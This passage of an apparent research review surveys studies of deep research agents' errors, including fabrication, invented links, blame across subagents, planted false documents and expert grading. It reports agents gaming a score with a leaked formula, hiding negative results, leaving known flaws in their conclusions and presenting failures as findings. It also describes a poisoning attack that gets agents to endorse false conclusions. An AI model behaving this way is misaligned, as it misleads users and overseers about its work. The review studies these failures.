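Kimi K2 had three times as many generation failures as Google's agent, but its RACE score was less than three points lower. The agents look much more alike in their RACE scores than in their failure counts.

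Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the failures and may have been lenient toward reports from Google's own agent. Its labels agreed well with those of four experts on reports from two other agents (Krippendorff's alphas of 0.82 and 0.85), but these figures cover only the three broad groups. They don't show whether the model can tell fabrication from, say, a lack of analytical rigor, so the 18.95% is less certain than the group totals.

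### How an early error spreads

To see where unsupported claims come from, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked the intermediate steps of six agents. They reconstructed the traces from what each product shows its users, then split them into single actions and claims. They look for four kinds of hallucination, a term they use more broadly than most researchers:

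- Grounding errors are claims that no retrieved source supports (fabrication) or that cite the wrong source (misattribution).
- Noise-induced errors occur when an agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- Intent errors are actions that depart from the request, or conditions in the request that the agent ignores.
- Propagation errors are later actions that build on an earlier hallucination.

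Each agent fabricated between 9.8% and 15.1% of its claims and gave the wrong source for between 7.5% and 21.4%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose tasks on which two other agents had hallucinated the most. They also wrote 25 questions that have no answer.

Only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions built directly on an earlier hallucination, but errors that did spread often started early. Zhan and colleagues divided each run into three equal parts and traced connected errors back to their source. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the sources were in the first third, compared with the 33% expected if they were evenly distributed. An agent that decides early that *H. pylori* causes acne, for example, may spend the rest of the run looking for treatments instead of testing the claim.

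The agents also used less of what they retrieved later in a run, even when its quality improved, and they favored points that appeared many times. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. The difference may partly reflect the method, which counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group has more chances to count. A real preference for repetition would be a problem when several sites have copied one press release, or when only one page reports the best study.

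Zhan and colleagues apply the same error categories to the benchmark's 50 fixed-answer tasks and 50 open-ended ones. Misattribution was more common on the open-ended tasks, where agents write many more citations. Most other errors, including fabrication, were more common on the fixed-answer tasks. This may only be because those tasks were harder, since half came from BrowseComp and the other half had no answer. Still, it is evidence against the idea that agents fabricate mainly when they write reports. Fabrication may be harder to notice in a report, where it can be one unsupported sentence among 150, than on a fixed-answer task, where it usually leads to a wrong answer that the tester notices.

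Results on the unanswerable questions also show that refusing to answer isn't always a sign of good judgment. An agent from Salesforce rejected 80% of these 25 questions and one from Qwen rejected 72%, but neither correctly answered any of the 25 questions that did have answers. Google's agent didn't reject any of the unanswerable questions in either of two tries.

### Which subagent introduced the error

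Many research agents consist of several agents: a searcher that condenses pages, a researcher that turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares each agent's output with its input in three open systems, using GPT-5 mini as the judge. It distinguishes claims that the input doesn't support from three citation errors: relying on input that had no citation, giving no citation, and giving an incomplete set of citations.

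The results for Nvidia's AI-Q, the highest-ranked of the three systems, look contradictory at first:

| Part of AI-Q | Sampled sentences or snippets with an error | Share of the final report's errors that began there |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copying snippets | 3.8% | none |
| Searcher, summarizing several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

The orchestrator had a much lower error rate than the researcher but was blamed for most of the errors in the final report. One reason is that the report doesn't use everything in the researcher's notes. Another is that the method works backward from each faulty sentence in the report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops part of its citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for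 which the orchestrator was the last agent at fault, and fixing the orchestrator might reveal some of the researcher's errors.

About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation errors. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small open model in every role, 95% were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. The researchers suspect that model strength explains the difference better than system design, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

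The method is only moderately accurate on individual sentences. Its verdict exactly matched that of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

The researchers also tried two simple changes to AI-Q. In one, they replaced the notes from AI-Q's own researcher with the original snippets. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Each change raised the share of claims with adequate citations from about 64.5% to 70% and left the RACE score almost the same. The gain could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of three to four points. The first change also raised the share of accurate citations from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is slightly stronger evidence that giving the writer fewer summaries of summaries helps.

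### False sources

Sometimes an agent reports its source faithfully but the source is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they chose a false conclusion and added documents supporting it to what the agent could retrieve. They put none of these documents on the public web, which the agent could still search. They tested two open frameworks with three models each, and counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion. Merely mentioning or refuting it didn't count.

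Without the added documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% did. More documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered either, but the timing did:

| When the agent received the false material | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
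| During the research | 44.2% |
| Just before writing | 85.5% |

An agent that sees the material early can still find evidence against it, but one that is about to write has finished searching. The two studies tested different situations, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that agents neglect later evidence. Evidence that arrives late in an ordinary search competes with many earlier notes, while material added just before writing may go more directly into the report.

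A model could adopt a misleading document's conclusion during research even though it had judged the document misleading when checking it was the only task. Zhu, Li and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and these five included the three that ran the agents.

Telling the agent to verify its evidence, or having a second agent check the finished report, helped to varying degrees. In one of the frameworks, the rate without any defense ranged from 60% to 76% across models. With both defenses, it was 15% for the best model but 62% for the worst, which did slightly better with either defense alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

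Google's agent endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. But the researchers could only give it the documents as files, and a user's own files warrant more trust than a page the agent found on the web. None of the experiments included fixed-answer tasks, so they don't show whether writing a report makes an agent more likely to endorse false conclusions.

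### Flaws that agents notice but don't fix

An agent may also find its own mistake and report the conclusion anyway. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied agents that carry out whole scientific projects, from reading the literature and running experiments in code to writing a paper and reviewing it. Eight combinations of a model and an agent program each attempted 100 tasks, drawn mostly from published research, for 800 runs in total.

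Experts read complete runs and defined 45 patterns of failure. An automated judge with access to the code, data and logs then found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its review and still reported the unrevised conclusion. One agent noticed that the baseline for its method was broken. A one-line change would have fixed it, but the agent didn't make the change and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim.

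The equivalent in a report for the dermatologist would be to recommend testing in the opening, then admit near the end that the agent found no good treatment trials. A presence criterion for limitations would give this report credit.

The 82.5% may not be precise. The judge agreed well with experts overall on 50 runs that both had labeled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance). But Fei and colleagues treat the group of patterns that includes this one as less certain, because labeling them requires more judgment than comparing a paper with its code. For instance, the judge has to decide whether a flaw was critical or just a limitation that the agent was right to disclose.

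Fei and colleagues found the same failures in all eight combinations and conclude that today's models lack the ability to check their work and change course. But six of the eight used the same agent program, Claude Code, and none of the eight forced the agent to resolve its own objections before finishing. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that a program that blocked the report until the agent fixed the flaw or withdrew the claim might prevent many of these failures without a better model.

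The projects also show how a measurable target changes the failures. Thirty of the tasks had a numerical score to improve, and on some of these the agent raised the score without doing the research. In one, it was supposed to learn to solve equations from training data, but the instructions mentioned the exact solution, and the agent submitted that formula without reading the data. The 70 open-ended tasks had no such score, and common failures on them included hiding negative results and substituting an easier measure of success. Fei and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly, because the tasks also differ in subject.

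### Categories that recur

The five lists of errors use different names for many of the same faults:

| Fault | Yu and colleagues, on reports | *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | Zhan and colleagues | *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Fei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | synthesis hallucination | strategic content fabrication | fabrication | hallucination | hallucinated evidence, untraceable claims |
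| Departing from the request | goal drifting | misunderstood requirements, content off specification | intent errors | – | goal drift |
| Not using or reconciling evidence | contradiction neglect | poor handling and integration of information | noise-induced errors | – | contrary evidence left unaddressed |
| Missing or wrong citations | – | – | misattribution | three citation errors | citations that don't support the sentence |
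| Not checking or correcting the work | – | verification failure | – | – | noticed flaws left in place |

Only unsupported claims appear in all five lists. Departing from the request and neglecting evidence appear in four. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* lists neither, but it was designed only to find claims and citations that don't match an agent's input. These three faults are probably real and widespread, since the teams worked with different agents and tasks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent discoveries would be, because the teams read much of the same earlier research and several used the tasks in DeepResearch Bench.

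The frequencies can't be compared, however, because the studies count different things. Yu and colleagues count runs with at least one error, *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* gives each type's share of all failures, and Zhan and colleagues give the share of claims affected. If 10% of the claims in 150-claim reports were unsupported, only about 4% of the reports would have no unsupported claims, even if the errors came in groups of five. Yet Yu and colleagues' judge found no unsupported synthesis in 75 of Open Deep Research's 100 runs. Zhan and colleagues chose harder tasks and tested other agents, which explains some of the gap, but the judge probably also didn't flag many smaller inventions.

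## How reports hold up in use and under expert grading

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmark tasks that language models graded or labeled. Researchers have also tested commercial products directly and asked specialists to grade work in their own fields. The most careful studies are also the smallest, because a specialist may need days to grade one report, while a program can check thousands of links quickly.

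### Links that lead nowhere

Readers can check whether a link is dead without knowing the subject. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, automated this check with a program that requested each cited page and counted the link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. The program then looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues treated the address as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed and later gone offline. OPPO's team similarly found agents making up professional-sounding content in benchmark reports.

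The first part of the audit used reports that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. Their links add up to 23,269. (The paper gives a total of 53,090, which may include systems that the team left out of the analysis.)

| System | Links per task | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Deep Research, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
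| OpenAI's deep research agent | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 3.0 to 24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

An average report from Google's agent therefore had about 15 invented links (113.1 × 0.133), and an average report from OpenAI's agent had one or two.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%), but the agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 73% of their links. OpenAI's agent invented less than 4.8% of its links, a lower rate than OpenAI's four search models, which invented 5.4% to 8.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, invented 13.3% of its links as a research agent and 4.8% with ordinary search. How a company builds its product seems to matter more than whether the product does deep research. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only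 pages it has visited, but they can't confirm this from outside the company.

They describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never copied counts as invented. Some servers also block automated requests but let people in. The team excluded the most common refusal code for this reason but still counted timeouts and most other errors as dead links. When it later used a real browser to open 600 links that its correction tool had been unable to classify, only 11% were dead. Both companies' agents have since moved to newer models, so the 13.3% is weak evidence about what a user gets now.

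### Dead links by field, and a way to remove them

To compare fields, Rao and colleagues tested three models with ordinary search on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links in the answers, 8.2% were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

The differences were larger for individual models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where the rate was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't measure whether the working links supported the claims. Onweller and colleagues found that working links that failed to support the claim were more common than dead ones. Rao and colleagues also cite Perplexity's DRACO benchmark, on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

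Dead links are at least easy to fix. The team wrote a short program called urlhealth, which a model can call to test its links before it finishes an answer. On 435 of the ExpertQA questions, it had this effect:

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large enough to be credible despite some doubts about the numbers. The detailed results for GPT-5.1 list 0.6% expired links and another 1.8% that were probably invented, perhaps because these results include links that the model proposed and then dropped. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, and it ranks the models differently from the main audit, which found a higher share of dead links for Claude (9.4%) than for GPT-5.1 (8.5%).

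The model has to act on what urlhealth returns. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. A model could also replace a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the claim, and urlhealth wouldn't detect this.

### Investment reports and their forecasts

Investment reports contain forecasts, which a tester can check once the company publishes its results. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) used these forecasts to compare research agents with professional analysts. The team, from the bank JPMorganChase, collected 100 reports that two unnamed firms had written on 25 large American companies a few weeks before quarterly results. Four agents then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. The team had a language model work out what each firm's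 reports normally contain and added this to the agents' prompts.

GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on comprehensiveness, coherence, assumptions and depth of analysis. The table compares the agents with one of the two firms. The forecast error is a standard percentage error across six measures, such as revenue and earnings per share. The last column leaves out recommendations to hold a stock.

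| Writer | Quality, as graded by GPT-5 | Forecast error | "Buy" and "sell" calls that were right after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional analysts | 2.84 | 17.1% | 53.3% |
| Google's agent | 2.31 | 23.1% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity's agent | 2.12 | 27.6% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI's agent | 2.02 | 21.5% | 76.9% |
| Grok's agent | 2.02 | 17.5% | 61.8% |

Each of the three columns ranks the writers differently. Grok's agent shared the lowest grade for quality but had the smallest forecast error of the agents. Google's agent had the best grade but forecast less accurately than two of its rivals. How well a report argued its case was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its forecasts.

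The analysts' lead in forecasting also depends on which measure is being forecast. Their errors on revenue, operating income and two other profit measures were well below those of every agent. For operating income, the analysts were off by 5.3%, compared with 16.8% for the best agent. But they were off by 51.9% on free cash flow, the cash left after a company's investments, while the agents were off by between 9.5% and 18.5%. The simple average of the errors on all six measures was slightly lower for Grok's agent (17.1%) than for the analysts (18.3%).

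The agents' success with stock recommendations is limited evidence of their skill, because each figure is based on at most 50 reports, and on fewer after the team excluded "hold" recommendations. Recommendations on similar companies can also turn out right or wrong together when the market moves.

To choose a judge for the quality grades, Haque and colleagues compared three models with eight finance experts. They chose GPT-5, whose verdicts matched the experts' on 80% of pairs of reports, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4. The main finding depends on whether GPT-5 also graded the professional reports as an expert would, but these figures cover only the agents' reports. The criteria also favor the professionals, because they ask for the sections and explanations that a professional report usually has.

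The judge was used to save expert time, since each expert took tens of hours to grade a report. The comparison between the judge and the experts covered 32 reports, each graded by at least two people. Even at 20 hours per grading, that would be 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 hours of work.

### Models doing an organization's own work

Another way to set the standard is to use work that an organization already does and would have to accept or send back. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried this with its own tasks. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for this approach because benchmarks were all running into the same limits.

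In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and made one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

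Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Under a rubric, this work could earn credit for running an experiment, analyzing the results and stating a finding, even though the finding was wrong.

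The second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), appeared in November. Epoch's staff graded the work of six models by hand. No model met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for developers who want a model to grade its own reports.

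The 17-point gap is evidence that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in usefulness, but the estimate is not very precise. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points across tasks, then with 11 tasks, as in October, the standard error of each model's average is 20 ÷ √11, or about 6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 8.5 points, so the gap would be about two standard errors. The comparison is more precise if both models tend to score low on the same tasks, but attempting each task only once adds variation.

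The ranking was different in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 206 professional tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. An organization choosing between the two models would do better to try them on its own work than to trust either ranking.

Epoch's graders also know what Epoch's work normally looks like. In October, they marked down a crowded chart by Fable 5.1, and the designer's version was simpler. Most readers would probably agree about that chart, but on other points a different organization might accept work that Epoch would send back. The result that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks were kept. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates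 that work.

### Researchers grading an agent on their own question

People who have spent months on a question are best placed to notice what a report on it leaves out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked such people to grade an agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model has seen. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the findings.

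Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for running experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. Each question required a complete research project with experiments, which demands more than a report based on reading.

| Grade | Personas | Table data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
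| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall grades are rejections. The agent had no trouble with the engineering. It debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Its literature reviews also impressed the reviewers, and its first hypotheses resembled their own.

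The agent then gave up on those hypotheses too early. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent used less than half of its budget for model calls on each project.

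The agent also had automated reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In response, the agent narrowed its claims and added caveats but kept the same approach. That is at least more honest than leaving the conclusion unrevised, as Fei and colleagues often saw agents do.

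These two papers don't show whether the automated reviewers' verdicts are reliable enough to train agents on. The reviewers identified the problems, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside review tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agent gave that verdict too much weight.

The human reviewers weren't neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and co-wrote the study. Kirgis and colleagues chose them anyway because ordinary conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Some of the faults also leave little room for bias. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

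Two questions are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. Both models are older than those in Epoch's November round.

### A gap between checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They consider AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by its capabilities. All three also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so that study isn't independent support for their view.

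In Epoch's October round, models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Kirgis and colleagues found the same contrast within single projects. These results are good evidence for some kind of gap between the two types of work, which Wei's verifier's law would predict.

The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, because almost nobody has graded open-ended work the same way over time. Epoch's two rounds come closest. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% with Fable 5.1 to 82% with Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. If the tasks and grading were comparable, Anthropic made rapid progress on the kind of work that is supposed to lag. Fable's score on Epoch's benchmark index also rose, from 166 to a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But index points and percentages of criteria met are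 different units, so we can't tell from the two gains which kind of work improved faster.

Scores on report benchmarks are rising too. On DeepResearch Bench, the best initial result in 2025 was 48.88, and Yu and colleagues later measured 53.6 for Open Deep Research with GPT-5. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which include multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% and the earlier Opus 5 scores 65.8%, each plus or minus about 5 points.

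These gains suggest that open-ended work is improving, but they don't show how fast, because rubric scores can rise while reports get worse. The scales can also hide progress, since RACE leaves little room above the reference's score and the best BrowseComp scores are already close to the maximum. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks could therefore widen or close for reasons unrelated to the agents.

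Whether a program can check the result may not separate the tasks AI does well from those it does badly, either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The experimenters could measure the performance gain exactly, yet the best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's gain. The task was hard because the models had to find a new idea. By contrast, AI has solved difficult open problems in mathematics, where proofs can also be checked.

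Models may improve at different speeds on different parts of open-ended work. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. The comparison covers one scholar in one field, and a study design is only a plan. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a single gap between checkable and open-ended work, because study design has no answer key and the newest models did well at it.
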